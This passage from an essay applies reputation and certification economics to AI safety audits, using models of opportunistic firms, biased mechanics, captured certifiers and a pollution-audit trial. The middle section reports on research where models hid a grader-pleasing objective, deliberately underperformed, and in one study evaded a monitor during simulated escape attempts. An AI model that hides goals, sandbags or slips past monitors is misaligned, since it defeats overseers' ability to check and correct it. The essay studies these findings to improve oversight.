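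Short records protect a strategic developer more directly. In Liu (2011), *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, customers pay to look up a firm's past conduct, so they check only its recent conduct. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse lies further back than any customer will check, then exploits its good name and starts again. An earlier version of the paper found this cycle in every equilibrium of a wide class of games. A short record can even protect a firm whose current customers know it is opportunistic. They may still buy if they expect it to behave well for now in the hope of exploiting later customers who can't see as far back. An AI developer that changes auditors would have the same opportunity if the new auditor read only the latest reports.

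A developer might also remove bad results from its record, for example by abandoning a model after a bad audit and keeping the audit secret. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a firm that can erase evidence of poor quality for less than it would cost to provide good quality, for example by paying a customer to delete a review. Customers see the remaining reviews but not how many were deleted. Pei cites a finding that 99.3% of reviews on eBay were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied.

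In Pei's model, a firm can avoid exposure by erasing bad results, but this does not give it a high payoff. Customers know that a long-established honest firm will have a long record, so they distrust a short one, and every erased round keeps the record short. If firms tend to last a long time, the payoff a firm can expect at the start is close to the minimum it could get without a reputation. This is true even if only a small share of firms are opportunistic, so honest firms are also harmed by the suspicion that they might have erased results. The result depends on customers drawing the right conclusion from a short record, but young AI companies and new kinds of audit also have short records for innocent reasons.

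### When nobody knows how good the audit is

These calculations all assume that the detection rate is known. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, consider a firm that knows how reliable the evidence about it is, while its customers don't. In their example, a product has an environmental label that could be the result of a strict inspection or could be meaningless.

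Suppose a careful developer gets clean results 70% of the time under strict audits and a careless one 30%. Under lax audits, the figures are 95% and 70%. A long record with 70% clean results then fits a careful developer under strict audits exactly as well as a careless one under lax audits, and more audits of the same kind won't reveal which is the case. In an example with this structure, Deb and Ishii find an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing, however patient it is, although it could count on a payoff of nearly 1 if customers knew how reliable the evidence was. Sometimes, though, a firm does better by preventing customers from learning this than it could by committing itself to good conduct.

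Reputation works again if customers think the firm might be of a type that regularly does something to reveal the quality of the evidence, even when that hurts it somewhat. Doing this only at the beginning is not enough in general, so the firm has to keep doing it. In AI auditing, the natural way to do this is to give auditors a model with a known fault and see whether they find it.

### What is known about detection in AI audits

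Researchers at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would score highly, even where the grader was wrong. They then gave the model to four teams of researchers without telling them about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's training data found the objective, and the one team without that access did not.

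Three successes out of four are weak evidence for a detection rate of 0.75. If the four teams were independent trials with the same chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 0.19 to 0.99. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong. A small part of the training data explained the whole problem, and Marks and colleagues say this won't necessarily be true of a real flaw. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

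A second exercise was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an audit team could not reliably identify the models that deliberately performed below their ability. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed, while methods that examined their internal workings looked more promising but were not dependable. Further training consistently brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of deliberate underperformance would accuse some innocent developers.

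The exercise had only ten models and one audit team, so it can't supply a detection rate either. Some of the promising results came after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were which, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that such success is not strong evidence that a method would work in a blind audit. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the 0.25 in the example is only an illustration.

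There are more figures for monitoring, in which one AI model usually checks what another is doing while it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests the institute runs before models are released. In the technical account of the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might degrade.

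The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that in the most weakly protected of several simulated environments, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, against less than 15% for models tested earlier. The rate for the most recent model in the study was 32%. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor could read the model's actions but not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

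The institute also measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Models now need less written reasoning, which is one of the main things a monitor can examine.

These figures come from monitors watching models at work, and some attempts may have failed without any help from the monitor, so they are not detection rates for audits. They still suggest that an auditor can't assume a detection rate measured on one generation of models will hold for the next. Suppose the rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the auditor doesn't notice. After eight clean audits, it will put the probability that the model is safe at 0.81, when the correct figure is 0.61. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness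 and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so a change like this could easily go unnoticed.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite assessment can't establish how a system will behave afterward, so better measurements would not remove every doubt.

### Why access and variety matter more than repetition

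*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why an auditor's access affects what it can find. An auditor with black-box access can only give the system inputs and look at its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss failures that occur only in unusual circumstances. A developer that knows the tests may also have adjusted the model to do well on them without correcting the underlying flaw.

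"White-box" access lets the auditor examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. The auditor can then search for bad behaviour systematically instead of guessing, and look for harmful abilities that the model does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code, internal test results and deployment plans. With this, an auditor can trace a problem to its source and test what the developer's tests left out. The hidden-objective exercise fits this account, though one failed team is weak evidence.

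Deeper access can raise the detection rate for flaws that the auditor might have found anyway, so fewer audits are needed. It can also uncover flaws that a test of outputs would never find, however often it was repeated. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the results properly. A clean audit with a detection rate of 0.9 raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.81, but one with a rate of 0.25 raises it only to 0.36, even though the two certificates could have the same wording.

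A second kind of test helps for the same reason. Suppose an auditor has two kinds, each unable to find the flaws of 30% of unsafe models, and a model's chance of falling into one blind spot has nothing to do with its chance of falling into the other. Only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of unsafe models are then beyond the reach of both, and the highest belief that clean audits can justify rises from 0.59 to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.09) ≈ 0.83.

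If each test still has a detection rate of 0.25 for the flaws it can find, 12 clean audits of each kind are enough for a certificate, while no number of clean audits of only one kind would be. Variety also helps an auditor that can't run that many, since four clean audits of each kind bring the belief to 0.61, compared with 0.54 for eight of the same kind.

Adding a second kind of test helps more when it catches more of the models that the first misses. If both miss the same models, the second adds no more than another run of the first. Two audit firms that can only question the model will probably miss many of the same flaws, even if they are independent of each other. A single firm that questions the model and also reads the training records might find more than both of them.

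## When reputation makes repeated audits wasteful

Better access and more varied tests make each audit more useful, but a long series of audits can still give the auditor poor value. One benchmark for judging this is what the auditor would earn if it knew the developer's type from the start. Another is the most it could earn with commitment power, the ability to bind itself in advance to a policy and its consequences.

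In the 20-round example, the auditor earns 14.58 on average when a strategic developer can bluff, but would earn only 6 if it knew the developer's type. It could earn even more with commitment power. Suppose it promises a certificate in each of the first 19 rounds as long as the record is clean, and a one-half chance of a certificate in the last. In round 19, a strategic developer gets 1 + 1 = 2 by complying and 2 by breaching, so it is willing to comply until the last round. The auditor then earns 19 in the first 19 rounds and loses an average of 1.25 in the last, for a total of 17.75. Without commitment power, nobody would believe this promise, because the auditor would do better to refuse the certificate in the last round.

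### Four ways to lose

The auditor can certify an unsafe model or refuse a safe one, and measures against one mistake usually make the other more common. In the earlier example, a model needed eight clean audits. Suppose the auditor decides whether to certify after each audit, with a loss of 4 for each certificate given to an unsafe model and 1 for each refusal of a safe one. There is a 7% chance that the model is unsafe and passes all eight audits. It then receives four certificates on average, so the expected loss from this mistake is 0.07 × 4 × 4 ≈ 1.1. There is a 30% chance that the model is safe, in which case the auditor refuses it seven times before certifying it. The expected loss from these refusals is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, which is larger than the loss from certifying unsafe models.

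Some audits can't change the auditor's decision. In the earlier example, an auditor who knew about the 30% blind spot would refuse a certificate whatever the test found. But an audit can be worthwhile without changing anyone's beliefs. The first 14 audits in the 20-round example leave the developer's reputation at 0.3, yet the developer complies because it expects them. An audit is wasteful only if no result would affect a certificate and the prospect of the audit doesn't affect the developer's conduct.

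The last kind of loss comes from good developers who distort their conduct to look good. The committed developer can't do this, but a developer that shares the auditor's aims and is free to choose its actions can. The resulting damage may be much larger than one would expect.

### The mechanic who avoids necessary repairs

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic who sees one customer after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repairs she has made, but not whether the cars needed them.

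Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −4, and going elsewhere is worth 0. A customer then hires the mechanic only if the chance of the right repair is at least 0.8, the same threshold as the auditor's. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as her customers. A bad one replaces every engine, and so is right half the time. If everyone knew the mechanic was good, customers could hire her every time and she would always make the right repair.

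Now suppose there is a 5% chance that she is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines she sees, so each replacement doubles the odds that she is bad. After three replacements in a row, the probability is 30%. A fourth would raise it to 46%, and customers will not tolerate more than 40%, even if they expect good mechanics to be honest. A single tune-up would prove that she is good, because bad mechanics never do one.

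If the fourth car also needs an engine, replacing it earns her 1 today, but no customer ever hires her again. A useless tune-up loses her 4 today but shows customers that she is good. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, she then earns 1 in every later round, which is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The tune-up gives her −4 + 9 = 5 in total, so she chooses it. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general condition for this choice as a discount factor above (u + w) / (2u + w), where u is the gain from a right repair and w is the loss from a wrong one. In this example, the threshold is 5/6.

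The fourth customer can predict that, after three replacements, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either choice is right only half the time, so the customer stays away. But then three replacements are enough to end the good mechanic's career, so she has the same reason to do a useless tune-up after two. Customers therefore stay away after two replacements, then after one, and finally the first customer stays away too, so the mechanic and her customers all get nothing.

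The argument still works if only one mechanic in a million is bad. Customers would then leave an honest mechanic after 20 replacements in a row, which would happen to her about once in a million runs of 20 cars. She can't prevent this by behaving unpredictably. Customers hire her only if they expect a good mechanic to be right at least 80% of the time, so a good one can replace at most 70% of engines. Each replacement therefore still multiplies the odds that she is bad by at least 1.43.

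Assuming that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good simplifies the proof. Without this assumption, customers may hire her occasionally, but her average payoff still falls towards zero as she becomes more patient. Patience guaranteed a high payoff in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, but here it makes her more willing to act against a customer's interests to protect her record.

### When a concern for reputation does harm

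In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the conditions under which reputation is harmful. Customers must be free to stay away, and their absence must hide what the long-lived player would have done. Any action of the long-lived player that would attract them must carry some risk of a bad-looking result, and it must have another action that avoids such results. Losing customers must be its worst possible outcome. Finally, players who always do the right thing must not be too common relative to bad ones.

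The result can fail when one of these conditions is missing. If at least 60% of mechanics were committed to the right repair, customers in the numerical example would come no matter how the others behaved. When committed and bad mechanics are both rare, though, the committed ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to make a difference. A good mechanic could also prove herself by giving a customer money, but customers would still stay away unless the gift was worth more than the 1.5 that a customer loses on average from indiscriminate tune-ups. If customers could punish her more severely than by staying away, fear of that punishment could keep her from making the wrong repair.

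Showing later customers all the mechanic's decisions, including her diagnosis, would also solve the problem, but telling them whether the car ran afterwards wouldn't if she sometimes gets the diagnosis wrong. Ely and colleagues also consider a player who chooses how much of something to do, when outsiders see only one of two results. Reputation then does this kind of harm only if customers dislike both extremes, so the problem doesn't arise with an auditor who always prefers more safety work.

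A more patient customer may help. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A customer who expects to come back can accept one bad repair to find out that the mechanic is good, but a customer who comes only once has no reason to accept it for information that only others will use. However, *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) studies a long-lived principal and an expert who wants only to be kept on, even with nothing to offer. It finds that the expert's concern for reputation can still be too strong unless the two coordinate on extremely inefficient behaviour. So I would not count on a long-term contract alone to remove the problem.

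In *Bad reputation with simple rating systems*, Lorecchio and Monte propose shortening the record. In their model, simple ratings with limited memory work better than either a complete history or none. This advice is awkward for an auditor because short records also protect opportunistic firms, as in Liu's model. Shortening the record is more useful when the main danger is that good developers fear their records than when the main danger is that bad developers hide theirs.

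### A careful developer can look careless

None of these models is about AI, so the following is only an analogy. A careful developer tests its AI systems thoroughly, finds flaws and reports them. A careless developer may also have a long list of known flaws, because its systems have more flaws and users keep running into them. If the auditor only counts flaws, each honest report damages the careful developer's reputation, just as each necessary engine replacement damages the mechanic's. A developer close to losing its certificate might then describe a serious flaw as minor, or stop looking for flaws. An auditor who expects this can't put much trust in any report.

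Some of these conditions apply to AI audits. An auditor wants neither a developer that reports a serious flaw in every model nor one that never reports any. A refusal may also hide what the developer would have done, as it did earlier. But unlike a tune-up, which proves that the mechanic is good, silence does not prove that a developer is careful, because careless developers can keep quiet too. An auditor with deep access can also check whether a flaw is real and how the developer found it. I therefore expect some under-reporting, but not a total collapse like that of the mechanic's business.

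The auditor can reduce the temptation by recording who found each flaw. Suppose a careful developer reports a serious flaw in 60% of its releases, always from its own tests. A careless one reports such a flaw in 30% of its releases, and outsiders find one in another 60%. If the auditor counts all flaws together, it multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 when it learns of a flaw, so reporting one hurts the developer. If the auditor also records that the developer found the flaw itself, it multiplies those odds by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the same report helps the developer.

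Good players can distort their conduct long before they are in trouble. Wolitzky describes a two-round model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser shares the listener's aims but also wants to be trusted in the second round. The adviser avoids any advice that a biased adviser would give, so the listener learns nothing from the first round. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence before they endorse something risky. This holds when a highly regarded expert's failure is better evidence of low ability than a success is of high ability. A developer with a spotless record might likewise avoid a new safety method that would probably work better but could fail in public.

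### How trust runs down and recovers

Audits can also be wasteful because of how the auditor responds to its own trust in the developer. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study an agent whose quality lasts for a while but decays without effort. If the agent is an AI developer, shocks such as staff departures or new products hit it at random times. After each shock, its safety is good with a probability equal to its effort at that moment, and otherwise poor. Either way, its safety stays the same until the next shock. The auditor sees neither effort nor safety unless it pays for an inspection, which reveals exactly whether safety is currently good or poor. It can't fine the developer or commit to future inspections, so it inspects only to get this information.

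With the usual payoffs of 1 and −4, the auditor certifies the developer as long as it thinks the probability of good safety is above 0.8. Achim and Knoepfle find that the auditor certifies without inspecting when trust is high, which they call blind trust. When trust is low, it neither certifies nor inspects, which is blind distrust. It inspects only when trust is in between, where it is least sure whether to certify.

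A clean inspection raises trust to 1, so the auditor stops inspecting for a while, and the developer makes no effort during this break. If effort were worthwhile early in the break, it would be even more worthwhile later, when the next inspection is closer, so the developer would work throughout. Trust would then never fall far enough for the auditor to inspect, and with no inspection to prepare for, the developer would have no reason to work. Trust must therefore decline during the break. If shocks arrive once a year on average and the auditor starts inspecting again when trust falls to 0.9, the break lasts about 38 days.

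After the break, the auditor inspects at random and the developer makes some effort. Neither can be predictable, because if the developer worked hard, the auditor would have no reason to inspect, and if the auditor stopped inspecting, the developer would stop working. Trust falls more and more slowly, but stays above 0.8 until an inspection shows whether it is justified.

A failed inspection reduces trust to zero, and what happens next depends on what each side expects of the other. In a recovery, the developer works as hard as it can without a certificate, and the auditor returns on a predictable date, once safety has had time to improve. If the auditor returns when trust reaches 0.7, the wait is about 1.2 years with the same rate of shocks. The developer still has a 30% chance of failing, and if it does, the wait restarts. In a breakdown, the developer does nothing because it expects no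 inspection, and the auditor never inspects because it expects no improvement. Both outcomes can be equilibria for the same developer and auditor, although the auditor does at least as well with recovery.

*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) describes a similar trap. An agent with a bad name may rationally not try to improve it because others are unlikely to notice an improvement, while the same agent would work to keep a good name. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, by contrast, the trusted agent is the one that stops working. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) helps explain the difference. A better reputation weakens a firm's incentive to invest when outsiders learn mainly from good news, but strengthens it when they learn mainly from bad news, because a trusted firm then has more to lose. Prompt public reporting of AI incidents might therefore keep a trusted developer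 working between audits, though it would do less for a developer that people already distrust.

A developer can help avoid a breakdown by telling the auditor when it has fixed the problem. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, such a report prompts an immediate inspection, which both sides want if safety has improved. Some of the reports must be false, or the auditor would have no reason to check them. Reporting works only during distrust, and only if inspections are cheap enough and certificates valuable enough to the developer. A developer that still has its certificate would never report that its safety had slipped, because it would always send whichever message kept the inspectors away.

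### Why cheaper audits can make things worse

In this model, the developer works on safety only if inspections are fairly cheap, but making them even cheaper can end that effort. This can happen when a certificate is only just valuable enough to justify some work. If the cost of inspection falls, the auditor inspects more often, which shortens the periods of blind trust. The developer made much of its profit in those periods, when it had a certificate without working for it. It now has less to lose by failing, so it may stop working on safety altogether, even though the auditor continues to inspect it.

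In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, by contrast, cheaper audits benefit the overseer but reduce the good conduct it gets in the long run. The agency that the overseer funds may be committed or strategic, and it knows whether an audit is in place before it acts. To apply this to certificates, suppose the auditor gains 1 or loses 4 as before, and the starting reputation is 0.3. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.99, each audit has a one-half chance of revealing what the developer did, and a strategic developer profits only from breaching.

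An audit is worth 5 to the auditor if it makes a developer comply when it would otherwise have breached. If an audit costs 0.5, the auditor is therefore willing to relax when the chance that the developer is strategic falls to 0.1, which is equivalent to a reputation of 0.9. If the cost falls to 0.25, the auditor relaxes only at a reputation of 0.95. One conclusive clean audit has to raise the developer's reputation from 0.3 to that higher level, and it is strong enough evidence to do so only if strategic developers comply less often beforehand.

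| | Audit costs 0.5 | Audit costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation at which the auditor relaxes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a strategic developer keeps its certificates | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Share of all rounds in which the developer complies, in the long run | 33.3% | 31.5% |
| Auditor's total discounted payoff | 10.7 | 17.9 |

The auditor gains because it pays less for audits and wastes fewer certificates on strategic developers. Long-run compliance falls because more of those developers are caught and excluded, and then have no reason to comply. I would not call this wasteful, since the auditor is better off. But anyone who judged the cheaper audits by the number of compliant releases would wrongly conclude that the audits had failed.

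Cheaper audits also give more developers a chance to be certified. At a cost of 0.5, the auditor never audits or certifies a developer with a reputation below about 0.14, even one that is really committed. At a cost of 0.25, this limit falls to about 0.10. Cheaper audits have a drawback for long-run compliance, but better detection at the same cost raises compliance among developers that the auditor would have audited anyway.

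These results show what can happen in particular equilibria, and neither model gives a reason to think cheaper audits usually do harm. The most direct evidence suggests that more auditing helps. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* cites Benjamin Olken's study of village road projects, which found that announcing a higher chance of an audit reduced the amount of money that went missing.

### When a bluff gives the auditor what it wants

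The mechanic wants what her customers want, but she ends up useless to them because she has to make the wrong repair to look good. The strategic developer in the 20-round example wants only certificates, but it has to meet the standard to look good, so it serves the auditor well for at least 14 rounds. A bluff about conduct is therefore useful when a fully informed auditor would still approve of the developer's actions. Such an auditor would object to a bluff about the model from the first certificate, because passing the audit does nothing to make the model safe.

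The auditor must also be able to keep learning about a developer after refusing it a certificate. Otherwise a good developer can lose its certificates permanently after one run of bad luck, and fear of a similar loss drives the mechanic to make bad repairs.

Some doubt about the developer also has to remain, or it may become complacent. Mailath and Samuelson consider a competent firm that works hard to distinguish itself from inept ones, which can't do good work. Suppose a firm that works hard fails 10% of its audits and an inept one fails 50%. A failed audit lowers a reputation of 0.999 only to 0.995, so the firm has little reason to keep working hard. Now suppose that before each round there is a 5% chance that the firm gets new management, which has only a 30% chance of being competent. The firm's reputation then can't be above 0.965 at the start of a round, and a failure at that level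 lowers it to about 0.85. If working hard costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always does so.

Finally, the audits must cost less than the good conduct they produce is worth. In the 20-round example, the auditor earns 8.58 more than it would if it knew the developer's type, or about 0.43 per audit. If each audit costs more than that, all 20 together cost more than the gain. Even when the audits are worth their cost, an auditor without commitment power has a reason to skip those it expects the developer to pass. If the developer realises this, it no longer has a reason to comply.

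## Whether the auditor can be relied on to look and to report

In the numerical example, the auditor loses 4 whenever it certifies a developer that does not meet the standard. In practice, most of that loss falls on other people. The auditor usually earns a fee, and in many industries the audited firm chooses the auditor and pays that fee. Such an auditor may lose a client if it refuses a certificate, but lose nothing if it issues a false one. The developer then does not need to bluff the auditor, because the two can mislead the public together.

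A developer benefits from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor misses an unsafe model 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer hires three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report, an unsafe model passes 27% of the time.

### How much a good name is worth

The usual defence of paid auditors is that a certificate from a known liar would be worthless, so auditors have to protect their reputations. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when this is enough to keep a certifier honest. In each round, a new producer has one item to sell. Its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the producer knows it. A certifier will examine the item and announce its true quality for a price p. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so certification is worth buying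 for items with a quality of at least 2p. The rest sell uncertified for p, which is their average quality.

The certifier could also sell a false top grade. A producer with a poor item would pay up to 1 − p for one, because the item would then sell for 1 instead of p. But buyers discover the true quality when they use the item, and they never trust that certifier again.

Suppose examining an item costs nothing and p is 1/4, the price that earns an honest monopolist the most. Half of all producers pay it, so honest work brings in 1/8 per round on average. A bribe can be worth 3/4, which is six rounds' income. The certifier stays honest only if its later income is worth at least as much as the bribe:

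(1/8) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3/4.

This requires a discount factor of at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

Competition between certifiers makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers shared the work equally at the same price, each would have half as much future income to lose, and the required discount factor would rise to 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. Charging slightly more than the monopoly price can also help, because uncertified items then sell for more and their producers offer smaller bribes, though in this example it reduces the required discount factor only from 0.857 to 0.854.

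The model also explains why outside certifiers exist. A certifier that serves many producers risks the income from all of them when it takes a bribe from one. If ten producers took turns selling, each would need a discount factor of 0.96 to keep its own announcements honest, while a single certifier serving all ten would need only about 0.86. With two producers, each would need 0.82, so the certifier would have no advantage. Few companies build frontier AI models, so an auditor that specialises in those companies gains less from this pooling than one that audits thousands of ordinary firms.

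Strausz assumes that every false certificate is discovered, which is doubtful for AI. If only one in four were, the required discount factor in the example would rise from 0.86 to 0.96.

Bribes are often indirect. The accounting firm Andersen approved false accounts for the energy company Enron, allegedly in return for lucrative consulting work. In response, the United States separated auditing from consulting in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose by cheating. But the separation also makes bribes harder to pay. If an indirect bribe is worth only half as much to the auditor as it costs the payer, the discount factor required for honest auditing falls from 0.86 to 0.75. The Act's net effect therefore depends on how much of the consulting income was a reward for lenient audits.

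A certifier can also cheat just to save effort. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz attributes the unreliable testing mainly to cost-cutting.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is harder to capture if it reveals less precise information, though it may also earn less. If the best grade covers a wide range of quality, buyers will pay less for an item that has it, so a producer with a poor item will offer a smaller bribe. A simple pass or fail might therefore be more trustworthy than a detailed score, even though it gives the public less information.

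### Building trust and then selling it

Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave high grades to complex products built from risky mortgages. When critics accused them of being deliberately lax, the agencies replied that they had too much reputation to lose. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this reply in a formal model and finds that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products.

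Some invented figures show why. Suppose half of all complex products are bad, and an honest agency collects a fee of 1 only for the good ones. Giving a bad product a good rating earns the same fee, but there is a 10% chance that the public finds out and the agency loses all its later income. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth nine times the agency's average earnings per round, so the expected loss is 0.9 times those earnings. An agency with no other work earns an average of 0.5 per round and expects to lose 0.45, which is less than the fee, so it cheats. If it also earns 1 per round from other work, it expects to lose 1.35 and stays honest. With these figures, the agency stays honest only if other work supplies at least 55% of its income.

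By this argument, a large professional services firm has more to lose from issuing a false AI certificate than a small specialist does. That holds only if a scandal would damage the rest of the firm's business, and if that business doesn't come from the same developer.

An agency may also be honest at first and lax later. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, accurate ratings build the agency's reputation, and once its reputation is good enough, it can profit from inflated ones. Safe products sometimes fail, so investors who trust the agency will attribute a failure to bad luck. An auditor that behaves this way exploits the public's trust as a strategic developer exploits an auditor's, so a long record of sound certificates does not prove that the next one is sound.

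The temptation to be lax changes with the market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a rating agency's reputation depends on its fees, the risk of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. In a boom, agencies can collect more fees, and fewer failures occur that would expose a lax rating. A rush of AI releases could affect auditors in the same way.

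A certifier may want to avoid looking too accurate. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows that a reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away poor ones, whose fees the certifier also wants. Once that reputation is strong enough, the certifier may deliberately make its work less informative. A second certifier reduces this problem if each seller uses only one certifier, but can make it worse if sellers collect several certificates.

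### A trial with factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take measurements.

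The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

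The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half stayed with the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

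Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare how honestly auditors reported under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
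| Repeat readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with repeat readings (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had apparently invented figures just good enough to pass without attracting attention. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

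The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. When a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its electricity. For plants less than 50% above the limit, the figure was under 10%. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour only where the violations they revealed were likely to bring severe penalties. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and it drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

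The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They had good reasons for combining the reforms. Without random assignment, an auditor that expects repeat checks can still profit from a reputation for leniency. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and do no more work. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

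The package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What might not carry over to AI

The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI audits is in measurement. In Gujarat, a college could repeat an auditor's measurement of the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap between the two readings was good evidence of a false report. Two AI auditors can disagree honestly, so a gap between their findings is weaker evidence that either report is false.

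Suppose a second auditor rechecks an unsafe model after the first reports it clean, and each has a 25% chance of detecting the fault if it does the work. An honest first auditor misses the fault 75% of the time, and the second finds it in a quarter of those cases, so the recheck contradicts an honest auditor about 19% of the time. If the first auditor did no work and reported a clean audit, the recheck contradicts it 25% of the time. A contradiction therefore multiplies the odds that the first auditor was dishonest by only 1.33. With a detection rate of 90%, the two figures would be 9% and 90%, and a contradiction would multiply those odds by ten.

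Planting faults would make the check more informative. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person who hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An honest AI auditor with a detection rate of 0.25 would find at least one of ten planted faults 94% of the time, while an auditor that never looked would find none. The auditor must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, or it could work carefully only on the tests.

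Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 firms audited its plants, and all had to make the same standard measurements. Only a handful of organisations can audit frontier AI, and one that is good at testing for biological risks may know little about computer security. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex financial audits. They add that a concentrated market can give auditors stronger reasons to protect their reputations, as in Strausz's model, but that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

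The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's utilities, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the trial. Even so, around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. A reform that makes auditors more honest gives a developer with something to hide more reason to avoid a voluntary audit.

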